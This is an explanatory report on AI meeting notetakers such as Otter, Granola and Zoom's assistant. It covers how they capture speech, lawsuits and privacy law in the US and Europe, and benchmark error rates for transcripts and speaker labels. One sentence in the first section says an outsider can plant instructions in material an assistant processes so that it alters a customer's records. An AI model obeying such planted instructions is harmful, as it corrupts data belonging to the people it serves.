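# Organizational risks of AI assistants that record and summarize workplace meetings

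## What ambient meeting assistants are and how they work

An ambient assistant is software or a device that captures conversation by default, or with little action by the user, and turns it into text, summaries and a searchable memory. Most of those in offices are notetakers, which handle only meetings. Current examples include Otter, Granola, Zoom's AI Companion and Google's "Take notes for me". They use speech recognition to transcribe the conversation and a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to condense the transcript into a summary and a list of tasks. ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026) reports that such a tool can deliver the main points and a to-do list for every participant seconds after an hour-long video call.

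Researchers have worked on machine transcription of meetings for more than twenty years. *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi et al., 2026) lists the collections of recordings the field has relied on, including 72 hours of academic meetings published in 2003 and 100 hours of product-design meetings from 2006. Most of that work treated each meeting as a separate problem, whereas commercial products now keep the text of successive meetings, answer questions about it, and pass the results to other software.

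Employers disagree about whether using AI meeting assistants is wise. Amy Dufrane, who heads the human resources certification body HRCI, told the Associated Press, "I don't think companies should use it at all." Many companies use them anyway. An organization's risk depends heavily on practical details, such as which microphone picks up the speech, which companies process it and who can search the text a year later.

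### One meeting, from microphone to follow-up

One participant in a video meeting can transcribe it with Granola, a notetaker that runs on the user's own computer. The software captures sound from the user's microphone and whatever the computer is playing. According to Granola, capture begins only after the user opens a note for the meeting or clicks a notification; if the user opens the note early, transcription starts automatically at the scheduled time. The software cannot separate one application's sound from another's, so music playing in another application ends up in the transcript.

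Recording stops less reliably than it starts. Granola stops when it detects the end of the call, after 15 minutes without new audio, or when the computer goes to sleep. If the user goes straight into another call and the meeting application keeps the microphone open, both conversations may end up in one transcript.

A speech recognition model then turns the sound into words, usually on another company's servers. Granola's *Security, privacy, and how it all works* lists Deepgram and Assembly among the company's transcription providers, and OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose models write the summaries, so the content of one meeting can pass through three firms. At 180 words a minute, the pace in Porada and colleagues' simulated meetings, an hour of unbroken talk comes to about 10,800 words. Some systems use a language model to correct errors in jargon and product names in this raw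 text.

To show who said what, the software uses diarization, which splits the audio by voice but yields only anonymous labels such as "Speaker 1". Products then match names to these labels in different ways. Some compare each voice with a sample that the person recorded earlier. Granola can take the display names from Zoom, Google Meet or Microsoft Teams. If it can't, it labels audio from the microphone "Me" and everything else "Them", and its language model infers who is who from the conversation. ABC News reports that many notetakers also compute a voiceprint, an acoustic signature of each speaker.

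Next, a language model receives the labeled transcript with instructions to write a summary and list action items, each with a person responsible. Barry's *When AI Attends Every Meeting, What Effect Does it Have?* describes how Slackbot, the assistant that Salesforce has built into its Slack messaging service, separates decisions and tasks from general conversation. This step leaves out most of what was said, and many readers will see only the summary and action items.

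The assistant then saves the results in a lasting store, the meeting memory, which can hold audio or video recordings, transcripts, summaries, action items and derived data such as voiceprints. Products differ in what they keep and for how long. Granola keeps the text but no audio. Barry notes that Slack stores data from paid accounts indefinitely unless an administrator sets a limit. A summary may also be in a shared folder, an email inbox and a chat channel at once, and deleting one copy does not necessarily delete the others.

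Three weeks later, a colleague who missed the meeting asks the assistant what delivery date the team promised. The software searches the memory for relevant passages and places them in the language model's input, and the model writes an answer. Zoom advertises this kind of retrieval across meeting summaries, transcripts and notes, as well as files in Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive. If the search misses a relevant passage, the answer will leave it out, and the colleague, who gets only a sentence or two, may never open the transcript.

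Some assistants also carry out follow-up tasks. After a call, Slackbot posts its summary in a Slack channel, updates the matching sales records in Salesforce and logs the next steps. It does this through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. An error that would once have stayed in somebody's notes can now change a customer's file. An outsider can also change the file by planting an instruction in the material the assistant processes.

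### Four ways to capture the speech

The oldest familiar form is the visible bot, which joins the call as an extra participant. Once a user has connected Otter's notetaker to a calendar, for example, it scans upcoming events for meeting links and joins the calls by itself, on Google Meet, Zoom or Teams. Carleton College's *An Uninvited Guest* warns that a user who stops using the tool may not stop the bot, because the calendar stays connected. Since the bot appears in the participant list, others can ask about it or remove it. Microsoft's *Identify external bots joining your Teams meetings* (2026) announced that Teams would detect and label outside bots and let organizers approve or deny them, in a rollout due to finish by October 2026. A further policy, described in Microsoft's *Admin policy to automatically block identified external meeting bots from joining meetings* (2026), lets administrators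 block the bots automatically.

A notetaker can also be built into the meeting platform. According to Google, the host of a Google Meet call clicks a pencil icon, or turns the feature on for all calls, and Google's Gemini model transcribes the conversation, saves notes to a Google Doc and emails a recap. No extra participant appears in the meeting. The employer's administrators control the feature through the same console as the rest of the platform, so this form is the easiest for an organization to govern.

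Software on one user's device is much harder for anyone else to notice. Granola is the best-known example, and Slackbot captures the device's audio in the same way. Granola's founders, Pedregal and Stephenson, call meeting bots "incredibly awkward" in *Why Granola doesn't use a bot*, but concede that without one, other participants cannot automatically see that Granola is running. Users can set up an automatic message in the meeting chat and a watermark on their video, and the app reminds them to ask permission.

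Wearable and room devices extend the same problem beyond the computer. Mehta (2026), in *The Anti-Granola is here*, tested the Vocci Ring, a notetaker, and felt uneasy that its design and faint light might lead people nearby to mistake it for ordinary jewelry or a fitness tracker. Granola released an Apple Watch app in July 2026, according to Hall (2026) in *Apple Watch just gained a brand-new app for AI meeting notes*. Some portable recorders work offline and upload the audio afterwards. So even if a company blocks bots and restricts software on its laptops, an employee's own recorder can capture the whole conversation from three feet away, as PYMNTS's *Your AI Notetaker Would Like a Word* (2026) points out.

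One product may capture speech in several of these ways. Zoom's assistant is built into Zoom but joins Teams and Google Meet calls as a guest. UW-Madison's *Invite Zoom AI (formerly AI Companion) to Join Third-Party Meetings* recommends limiting automatic joining to meetings the user hosts. Since August 2026, Google's note-taking feature has also worked for face-to-face conversations, using a phone or laptop in the room. Google's *Take Notes for me for in-person meetings is now available* (2026) specifies that the resulting document includes the complete transcript. A policy that only lists approved products therefore doesn't settle how each may capture speech.

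### Adding earlier meetings, email and voice samples

A notetaker that has only the audio of one call must guess at every unfamiliar name, but one that also has the project's emails can look the name up. Porada and colleagues, who work at Otter, measured how much this helps. They generated 160 imaginary organizations with staff, projects, emails, slides and 570 hours of synthetic meeting audio, so they knew in advance what a correct record would contain. They then ran 238 of the meetings through two systems, one made of OpenAI models and one of Google's Gemini models, under three conditions. Each system had only the audio in the first condition, and also had its own output from previous meetings in the second. The third added emails, slides, lists of names and a voice sample for each person.

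Earlier meetings alone made little difference. The large gains came with the third condition, mostly in names, numbers and technical terms. The OpenAI system scored 0.49 out of 1 on assigning tasks to the right person with audio alone, 0.50 with its earlier output and 0.69 with everything. In one example, the name of the person responsible for a task came out first as "Bevan", then as "Devin", and only with the full context as Devon Ashby, the name in the company's records. The same system transcribed "pacs.008", a code from a banking standard, as "PAX eight" until it had the project document. Written material accounted for nearly all the improvement on numbers, while both written material and voice samples improved task assignment.

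These gains may be smaller in a real office. The invented emails and slides contained no typos, and the researchers do not claim that their figures carry over to natural recordings. When they tested the Gemini system on eight real meetings, giving it only its earlier output and the meeting's title as context, the faithfulness rating also rose, from 3.50 to 3.63 on a five-point scale, but eight meetings provide very little data.

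I would expect the general pattern to hold all the same, since nobody can spell an unfamiliar surname from sound alone.

Richer context requires the organization to let the assistant search its email and store samples of its employees' voices. It also means readers can no longer assume that every name and figure in the notes was spoken in the meeting.

### Transcripts and minutes

A company secretary taking minutes records the decisions, the votes and perhaps some of the reasons. The secretary circulates a draft, members correct it, and the board approves it at a later meeting. Practice varies, and many team meetings never had minutes. But where minutes exist, people choose what to include and agree on the wording before the text becomes the official record.

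A transcript reverses the order by keeping all 10,000 words first, including the joke, the half-formed idea and the remark that its speaker withdrew a minute later. Somebody selects from it later, by searching the text for a purpose that the people in the room may not have foreseen. *AI note‑takers in the boardroom* (Sandle, 2026) places the tools within a broader trend, "the conversion of everyday workplace interactions into data".

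A model selects what goes into an AI summary, and often nobody has approved the result, but the summary is easy to mistake for minutes because it is short and has headings. Pragati Awasthi of Drexel University told Barry that workers do not expect the system to determine what counts as a decision. Another of Barry's interviewees, Roi Carmel of the meeting software company Spotlight.ai, said that transcription tools routinely miss the hesitation behind a decision. A summary may record that the team agreed on next steps but omit that one person disagreed and let the matter go.

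Organizations can turn the summary into ordinary minutes by having a person edit it and asking the group to approve it. The transcript still exists unless somebody deletes it, and it may differ from the minutes.

### How many people use them, and what they gain

The largest usage figures come from Google. Google (2025) reported that more than 50 million people used AI meeting notes in Google Meet in June 2025. In April 2026, *10 more announcements from Google Workspace at Cloud Next ‘26* (Kim, 2026) reported over 110 million attendees in a month, 8.5 times the figure a year earlier. That implies about 13 million in spring 2025, so either use roughly quadrupled within a few months or Google counted the two figures differently. The word "attendees" also suggests that Google counted everyone in the call, including people who never chose the feature.

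Surveys of workers give more modest figures. KEYT's *AI notetakers have sat in on 1 in 3 US workers' meetings* reports on a July 2026 online survey of 500 employed US adults. In it, 33.4% said a notetaker had been present in their work meetings, and another 22.4% could not say whether a tool had recorded them. The margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points. Kolmogorov Law paid for the survey and produced the article. If tools recorded some workers without their knowledge, the true share would be higher than workers report, but a survey of this kind cannot measure how much higher.

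Regular use is less common than exposure. In an October 2025 study by Software Finder, a platform that helps businesses choose software, 19% of surveyed workers reported frequently using AI to take meeting notes. The share was 26% among hybrid workers and 13% among in-person workers, according to TechRadar's *Younger workers are skipping meetings*. Use seems more widespread in technology companies. Executives and investors told Mehta that running a notetaker in the background is common practice, and some people there assume one is always on.

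Users most often cite saved time as a benefit; 69% did so in the Software Finder survey. Lazarus (2025) reports in *Gen Zers are using AI to skip meetings, get promoted faster* that three in ten respondents had skipped a meeting and relied on AI notes. The survey also links the tools to promotions and higher pay, but this is weak evidence of a benefit because ambitious people in well-paid office jobs may be quicker to adopt the tools.

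An experiment gives firmer support to the claim that people like the output. In *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (2025), participants who received fully automated notes rated their quality at 5.20 on average, compared with 4.20 among those who had minimal AI help (a transcript). They also enjoyed reading them more (5.30 compared with 3.93). But participants with more AI help engaged less with the material. That is a small loss for someone who would otherwise have missed the meeting, but it matters more for someone who was supposed to be thinking during it.

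Some workers need the transcript to take part in meetings. People with hearing impairments use transcription during and after conversations. Mehta recounts that users raised this point when the start-up Deveillance released Kalypta, an app that adds noise to a speaker's voice to confuse notetakers. A live transcript can also help people working in a second language, who can reread a sentence that went by too fast and look up a word without stopping the discussion.

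## The law on recording a meeting

Whether someone may lawfully transcribe a meeting depends mostly on where the speakers are and which of them have agreed. In the United States, the main statutes are wiretap laws written with telephones in mind, and since 2025 plaintiffs have used them in lawsuits over AI notetakers. European countries regulate such recording mainly as an employer's use of personal data.

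### One-party and all-party consent

The federal Wiretap Act, which lawyers also cite as the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, prohibits intercepting a conversation with a device. It makes an exception if one party has agreed beforehand, and that party can be the person recording. An employee who turns on a notetaker in a meeting she attends has therefore usually given all the consent federal law requires. Most states follow the same rule.

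California is one of about a dozen states that require all-party consent to record at least some conversations. Section 631 of its Invasion of Privacy Act prohibits unauthorized interception of communications in transit, and section 632 prohibits eavesdropping on or recording confidential communications without everyone's consent (Bleicher and Landis, 2026, *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*). The California Supreme Court treats a conversation as confidential if a party reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it. Someone who sees a recording notice and stays on the call will struggle to claim that expectation.

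People in a meeting cannot violate section 631 of the California Penal Code by listening to their own conversation, so plaintiffs use it mainly against the software company. Section 632 also applies to participants, including the colleague who started the recording. The employer may also be liable, because section 631 covers anyone who aids or employs an eavesdropper.

California law allows a plaintiff to recover $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damages, whichever is greater. The plaintiff can collect the $5,000 without proving any loss, according to the National Law Review. If a court counted each recording separately, recording fifty weekly meetings with one Californian who had not consented would cost $250,000.

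Under federal law, one party's consent doesn't protect an interception made in order to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong, such as invasion of privacy). A clear example is recording a colleague to blackmail him. Plaintiffs suing notetaker companies argue that the recording itself breaks California law, and that the user's consent therefore doesn't protect it under federal law either.

That argument is close to circular. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering California, requires a purpose other than the interception itself, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026). Inside Class Actions' *Data Privacy and Cybersecurity* describes a March 2026 case in which a federal court in Washington state also required a separate wrong. Using people's words to train a commercial model is a better candidate for a separate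 wrong than the recording is, because it happens afterwards and for the vendor's benefit. Whether such training is a tort is still an open question.

### A tape recorder or an eavesdropper

*The Collapse of Capability Theory* recounts Google's defense in *Ambriz v. Google*, a case about its call-center software, that its technology was "the modern equivalent of a tape recorder". If the comparison holds, an AI notetaker is merely a tool of the person who switched it on, and that person was entitled to hear the conversation. However, a tape recorder's manufacturer doesn't receive the recordings. Plaintiffs argue that a vendor that receives the speech on its own servers and uses it for its own ends is a third party listening in.

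Federal courts in California disagree about what a plaintiff must show to establish this. According to ZwillGen, a law firm, some judges ask whether the vendor used the data for its own purposes, and others ask only whether it could have. The judge in *Ambriz* applied the second test, which is easier for plaintiffs to meet. The judge in *Valencia v. Invoca*, another call-center case, did the same in November 2025. However, the plaintiffs in *Valencia* had also alleged actual use, according to Farley and Saladrigas (2026) in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*.

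Alleging that a vendor could read someone's messages may be enough to start a case but not to win it. In July 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled against the plaintiff in *Gutierrez v. Converse* because her evidence showed, at most, that a vendor could read her chat messages, not that it had read them in transit (Mayer Brown, 2025). *Gutierrez* had reached the stage where a plaintiff needs evidence, whereas in most of the AI cases the judge still has to assume that the allegations are true.

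The Wiretap Act exempts what a communications provider does in the ordinary course of its business. A federal judge in Illinois relied on this exemption in January 2026 to dismiss *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, in which a patient sued over an AI telephone service that transcribed and analyzed calls to dental clinics. Farley and Saladrigas explain that the judge considered the transcription and analysis essential to the service that the provider, RingCentral, was selling.

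This defense may work better for Zoom or Google Meet, which carry the call, than for Otter or Granola, which only capture its audio. It also has no effect on a claim under California law, but the patient in *Lisota* brought no such claim.

### The Otter, Granola and Google cases

The case against an AI notetaker that has gone furthest is *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*, in the federal court for Northern California. It began in August 2025 with the complaint in *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, and the court later consolidated four suits. Justin Brewer, who was not an Otter customer, had joined a call on which someone else was using the bot.

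The plaintiffs allege that Otter's assistant joins meetings automatically, records them, takes screenshots, and trains Otter's models on what it collects, without the consent of everyone present. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) describes a further allegation that readers of Otter's privacy policy could learn that Otter could keep conversations indefinitely only by connecting two separate passages, one allowing Otter to retain data for as long as its purposes required and another listing AI training among those purposes. The policy also made customers responsible for obtaining consent from their "co-workers, friends or other third parties".

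Otter argued that it cannot be a third-party interceptor because it provides a service at the direction of the account holder or host. Judge Eumi Lee rejected this argument at the pleading stage on August 13, 2026. She found it plausible that Otter kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes, which was enough for the eavesdropping theory to proceed, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that she also found the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged an injury. The federal wiretap claim, the core California claims and the Illinois biometric claims all survived.

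She dismissed the claims that Otter had gained unauthorized access to participants' computers but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. The claim for invasion of privacy survived only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider. Plaintiffs who said only that their conversations were "sensitive" had not alleged enough, according to O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*. Most complaints about ordinary business meetings would presumably face the same objection.

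Judge Lee decided that the allegations, if true, could support the claims. She did not find that Otter had broken the law, and no Otter customer was a defendant. O'Connell, a consultant to wealth managers, therefore overstates the ruling in writing that the court has held that a vendor can be a "liable eavesdropper" and that the consent laws reach its customers. Judge Lee did find the crime-or-tort theory plausible, which other plaintiffs can cite against the narrower reading in the Ninth Circuit.

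*Chamberlain v. Granola*, filed in the same court on July 30, 2026, concerns meeting capture that other participants cannot see. Tarra Chamberlain, a Florida resident who never used Granola, alleges that someone else's copy of the software intercepted her Teams or Zoom conversations. In *The Wave Continues to Build*, Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis (2026) call a class of non-users a novel theory, though Brewer was also a non-user. The lack of notice distinguishes Chamberlain's case. Her complaint quotes Granola's website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there."

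The complaint concedes that Granola offers ways to notify participants, but users must switch them on. It also alleges that Granola trains its models on anonymized meeting data by default on its free and business plans. PPC Land's *Granola sued for recording meetings without consent to train AI models* reports that each user on a business plan must opt out separately and that the opt-out applies only to later data. Participants without an account have no setting to change.

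According to PPC Land's summary, the complaint describes Granola as joining scheduled calls automatically, but Granola says the user has to act first. The difference might well matter to a judge because it affects who decided to intercept the call.

Barnes & Thornburg's lawyers thought Granola was in a worse position than Otter on notice, because people can see Otter's bot and leave the meeting. They also saw a weakness in Chamberlain's case. If the federal claim fails because the Granola user consented, a plaintiff from Florida will have only California law to rely on, and a nationwide class will be much harder to certify. In late October 2026, Bleicher and Landis were still describing the case by its allegations, with no ruling on whether those allegations state a valid claim.

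The plaintiffs in *Thele v. Google* allege that Google turned on Gemini features in their Gmail, Chat and Meet accounts by default, so that the AI could analyze private communications without users' consent. Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on July 7, 2026, because the plaintiffs had not shown the concrete injury that federal courts require for standing to sue.

Wen, a lawyer writing for Inside Class Actions, quotes the central finding that the plaintiffs had listed the kinds of data Gemini "could have" accessed but had not identified "what – if any – personal data Gemini actually accessed or used." They also could not obtain an order against future tracking, because they could disable the feature. Judge Wise allowed them to amend the complaint, and they had done so by late October.

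Judge Wise's and Judge Lee's rulings are compatible because the Otter plaintiffs alleged that the software had recorded, transcribed and kept their conversations, while the Google plaintiffs alleged only that something similar might have happened. Chamberlain also could not have disabled Granola on another person's laptop. For now, a vendor is therefore safer with a default setting that nobody can link to a particular conversation than with a notetaker that leaves a transcript with somebody's name in it.

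### Voiceprints in Illinois

A speaker who agrees to be recorded has not necessarily agreed to let software make a voiceprint that can identify her. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to give written notice and obtain a written release before collecting a voiceprint, and to publish a policy on how long it keeps such data. People can sue without showing further harm, with statutory damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since 2024 the law has limited a person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method.

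Companies that offer AI notetakers have been sued over voiceprints. *Otter.ai Handed BIPA Class Suit Over Voice Print Collection* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that Jasper and Michael Walker sued Otter in August 2025 on behalf of people whose voiceprints it had allegedly collected while they were in Illinois. The complaint in *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI*, filed in December 2025, focuses on the notetaker's speaker-recognition feature and participants who never consented to it. A September 2026 suit makes similar claims about Zoom's AI Companion (Richards, *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent*, 2026). Judge Lee's order let the Otter plaintiffs' biometric claims proceed, but nobody has yet proved at trial that a notetaker's voice data meets the statutory definition.

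Whether Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) applies will depend largely on how each product labels its speakers. A sound recording alone isn't a voiceprint. Software that measures each voice, stores the measurements and recognizes the same person next week seems much closer to what the legislature meant to cover, and the Otter plaintiffs allege that Otter's software does this. Software that tells speakers apart but discards its measurements after the meeting is harder to classify. A product that takes names from Zoom's participant list may not need to measure voices to name the speakers. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that in a June 2026 ruling on other voice recordings, a federal judge refused to dismiss a claim against Meta because the parties still disputed whether the company had obtained the recordings in a form that could identify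 the speaker.

The voice samples that helped Porada and colleagues' systems assign tasks would carry this risk in Illinois. An employer there can manage the risk for its own staff because the statute lets employers require a signed release as a condition of employment. It cannot impose that condition on a customer or supplier who joins the call.

### Recording staff in Europe

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a recording of a person's voice is personal data, and so is a transcript that links her to her words. An organization needs one of six legal grounds to process either. Consent is the most familiar, but it counts only if the person gives it freely. A release that an employee must sign to keep her job is therefore unlikely to qualify. Even when signing is optional, an employee may reasonably fear that refusing will make her look difficult, or as if she has something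 to hide.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in its 2020 guidelines on consent that employers cannot rely on consent for most processing at work. Under German law, consent can be valid where the employee gains an advantage or shares the employer's interest. A worker who asks for a live transcript because she is hard of hearing would be a good example, though her request doesn't establish consent from anyone else in the meeting. Anyone who has consented may also withdraw later, which is hard to act on when much of the transcript consists of replies to that person.

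Most private employers therefore rely on another legal ground, legitimate interests. They must identify a real interest, show that the recording is necessary for it, and weigh that interest against those of the people recorded. Necessity is hard to show for a routine team meeting, where somebody could write half a page of notes instead. Even an employer that can justify a summary must separately justify keeping the full transcript for years. Employees can object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the employer must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

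The employer must tell people what data it is collecting and why, whatever legal basis it chooses. It can hardly do so if it doesn't know that an employee has installed an unseen notetaker.

Under the GDPR, a vendor's legal role also depends on how it uses the recording. A vendor that handles the recording only on the employer's instructions is a processor, and the employer remains responsible for choosing and supervising it. If the vendor uses the conversation to train models for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. The employer must also justify sharing the conversation for that purpose. An American judge and a European regulator might therefore both examine the contract's terms on how the vendor may use recordings.

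### Works councils and inferred emotions

In Germany, an employer whose staff have elected a works council to represent them usually also needs the council's agreement. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a say over technical devices designed to monitor employees' behavior or performance. The Federal Labor Court interprets "designed" to include any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A searchable record of who promised what and how long each person spoke meets that test. If the employer and the council cannot agree, a conciliation board decides.

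The Hamburg Labor Court set a limit on this rule in January 2024, when it refused a works council's request to stop employees from using ChatGPT through private accounts. It did so partly because the employer had no access to the data and so could not use it to monitor anyone. That reason would not apply to a notetaker on a company account with an administrator's console. An agreement with the works council doesn't excuse a breach of data protection law. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2024 that such agreements must meet the GDPR's ordinary requirements, including necessity.

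In French companies with at least 50 employees, the employer must inform and consult the works council before introducing important new technology or any means of monitoring staff. The council has no veto, but a court can suspend a project if the employer fails to consult it properly. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre suspended a company's use of new AI tools until the consultation was complete, rejecting the company's argument that it was only running a pilot. French law also forbids collecting information about an employee through a device the employee wasn't told about beforehand, which makes hidden recording hard to defend.

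Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. One example they give of a banned system is one that tracks a hybrid team's emotional tone from its video calls. The ban applies regardless of the works council's view, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

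The AI Act's ban on inferring emotion does not cover inferences from written words alone. A notetaker may not use Jonas's rising voice to report that he was anxious, but the Act does not stop a language model from drawing the same conclusion from the transcript. Jonas would probably see little difference. The employer would still need a legal ground under the GDPR to keep the inference from the transcript, and would be unwise to assume it has one.

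### One call with people in three places

Suppose Alice, a customer in San Francisco, is on a call with Ben in New York and Jonas in Munich. Ben and Jonas work for the same group of companies, and the Munich office has a works council. Ben runs a notetaker on his company account. The others on the call can't see it, and he tells no one about it. The software keeps text but no audio, and its maker trains models on the text by default.

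New York requires only one party's consent, and Ben has consented. One party's consent is also enough under federal law, unless a court finds that someone intercepted the call to commit a separate crime or tort.

Because Alice is in California, Ben's location doesn't protect him. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied the state's all-party rule to a brokerage whose staff in Georgia had recorded calls with Californian clients. If the call was confidential, Alice could sue Ben and his employer under section 632, and the vendor under section 631 on the theory that Judge Lee has allowed to proceed. The defendants could argue that nobody "recorded" the call because there is no audio, but this helps much less under section 631, which covers learning the contents of a communication in transit.

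Jonas has the most protection. His employer gave him no notice, has no documented legal ground for the transcript, and has bypassed the works council if it made the tool available without an agreement. Germany's criminal code also punishes the unauthorized recording of private speech with up to three years in prison. A prosecutor would have to show that a live feed to a transcription service counts as a recording, and even then might have trouble prosecuting Ben, who is in New York.

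If Ben announces the notetaker at the start and Alice stays on the line, she loses most of her claim, though perhaps not all of it. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a pending California case about restaurant calls, the plaintiff argues that a notice that the call "will be recorded" did not disclose that an AI company would use it for its own purposes. Ben would do better to name the vendor and turn off AI training before the call.

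The announcement gives Jonas some of the notice he was missing, but the company still lacks a legal ground for recording him and the works council's agreement, and he would find it hard to object in front of a customer. Until the company has settled those points in Munich, Ben should leave the notetaker off when Jonas is on the call and write the notes himself.

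## Errors in transcripts, speaker names and summaries

An AI meeting assistant may transcribe a word incorrectly, credit a remark to the wrong person, or write a summary that omits an objection or reports a decision nobody made. Each step uses the output of the one before, so an incorrectly transcribed name can end up in the task list, where it looks just like a correct one.

### Misheard words

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of a transcript by its word error rate:

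word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced with other words, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number people spoke. If someone says "we should not ship before Friday" and the transcript reads "we should ship before Friday", the software has dropped one word of six, so the rate is 17%. The rate would be the same if the software had instead written "Fridays" for "Friday", because the formula gives every word equal weight.

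Porada and colleagues at Otter built OSynth, a benchmark that provides recent figures for whole meetings. It contains 570 hours of synthetic audio from 2,126 meetings at 160 simulated organizations. A language model wrote the dialogue, a speech generator voiced it, and other software added the acoustics of a conference room or a video call.

The table gives results for the OpenAI and Gemini systems on 238 of the meetings, with audio alone and with full context. It omits the middle of three context levels, which added only the system's own earlier notes and changed the results little. All figures are on a scale from 0 to 1, and higher is better for every measure except the word error rate.

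| Measure | OpenAI, audio only | OpenAI, full context | Gemini, audio only | Gemini, full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 0.162 | 0.144 | 0.099 | 0.095 |
| Spoken numbers and dates recovered | 0.680 | 0.883 | 0.960 | 0.975 |
| Technical terms recovered | 0.684 | 0.778 | 0.809 | 0.841 |
| Action items with the right owner | 0.485 | 0.690 | 0.069 | 0.630 |
| Speaker consistency across meetings | 0.220 | 0.476 | 0.265 | 0.349 |

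The average meeting in the collection has about 2,900 words, or 16 minutes of speech. At the full-context rates, the Gemini system would make roughly 275 word errors in a meeting of that length and the OpenAI system roughly 420. In an hour of unbroken talk, each would make between 1,000 and 1,550. Some errors are trivial, such as a missing "the", but when the OpenAI system was given only audio, about two thirds of its errors were in names, numbers and technical terms. Even with full context, it missed more than one in nine numbers and dates.

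These figures have several limits. Otter has a commercial interest in showing that context helps. The researchers tested general-purpose models with standard prompts, whereas finished products may add their own checks. OpenAI and Google have also released newer models since then. The speech is synthetic. Human raters picked out the invented meeting in only 56% of pairs, but they read transcripts and did not hear the audio. The generated voices paused much less than the real speakers whose voices the researchers had cloned.

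Transcription is less accurate in real conference rooms. In *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026) tested commercial and open speech systems on 129 real office meetings, each recorded with one room microphone. Word error rates ranged from 30% to 39%. These rates may overstate the mistakes, because about 30% of the speech overlapped and the formula can count simultaneous remarks as errors if the transcript puts them in a different order. Even so, the gap is large enough that Otter's figures probably describe a video call with decent headsets better than six people around a table.

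### The wrong speaker

OSynth's assignment accuracy measure is the share of a system's action items that name the right person as owner. With full context, the OpenAI system scored 69% and the Gemini system 63%. The remaining items had the wrong owner or none. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the researchers accepted partial names from the OpenAI system but required exact matches from Gemini. The exact-match requirement may help explain why Gemini scored 7% with audio alone, since people in meetings rarely say each other's surnames.

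Speaker consistency is how often a system gives the same person the same name from one meeting to the next. Both systems scored below 50%, even with full context. With audio alone, the OpenAI system called an engineer named Devon Ashby "Bevan" in one meeting and "Devin" in another two days later. Anyone who later searched the meeting memory for Devon's commitments could miss those from both meetings.

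Vispute and colleagues measured how much speaker errors add to word errors. They first counted only wrong words, then added words credited to the wrong speaker within a meeting, and finally required each person to keep one identity across all 129 meetings. The last column of the table shows how many people each setup found; the correct number was 12.

| System | Words only | Words and speaker, one meeting | Words and speaker, all meetings | People found (really 12) |
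|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 30% | 34% | 36% | 14–16 |
| AssemblyAI | 32% | 37% | 48% | 14 |
| PyannoteAI | 33% | 40% | 45% | 75 |
| Deepgram | 32% | 55% | 59% | 26 |
| OpenAI | 39% | 47% | 61% | 71 |

Deepgram and AssemblyAI made almost the same number of word errors, but Deepgram did much worse when the scoring included who said each word. The difference overstates how many words were attributed to the wrong speaker, because one misattributed word can count as both missing from the right speaker and added to the wrong one. AssemblyAI's setup found nearly the right number of speakers, but its error rate still rose by 11 points when it had to identify each speaker consistently. A plausible list of attendees is therefore poor evidence that the transcript puts the right words under each name.

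Vispute and colleagues compared these systems with ThyVoice, a product of Foyer, where they did the work. For all five rivals, they used PyannoteAI's voice matching to link speakers across meetings, so the third column does not measure each company's technology alone. ThyVoice scored 35% in that column, only slightly better than ElevenLabs.

The results matter most when people share a microphone. If everyone joins a video call separately, a notetaker can avoid much of the problem by taking names from the meeting platform. It cannot do this for five colleagues who join from one room as "Conference Room 2".

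Vispute and colleagues consider a misattributed word worse than a missing one. If the software misses Simone's promise to send a contract, a later search finds nothing, and somebody may ask her about it. If it attributes the promise to Marcus, the search returns a clear but wrong answer, and Marcus gets the reminder to send the contract.

### Accents, dialects and speech impairments

An average word error rate can hide large differences between speakers. If five people speak the same amount, and the error rate is 6% for four of them and 26% for the fifth, the rate for the whole meeting is 10%.

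*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. For each set, it compared error rates for a standard American or British accent with those for the accent the systems handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese-accented English. At a gap of 10 points, a person who speaks 500 words in a meeting has 50 more errors in her part of the transcript than a colleague with a standard accent who speaks the same number of words.

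The gap narrowed reliably over the four years in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it widened again with the latest releases. Most of the recordings are of people reading prepared sentences, and using the worst-served accent makes the gap larger than most speakers would experience. But the results give little reason to expect that newer models will fix the problem without specific effort.

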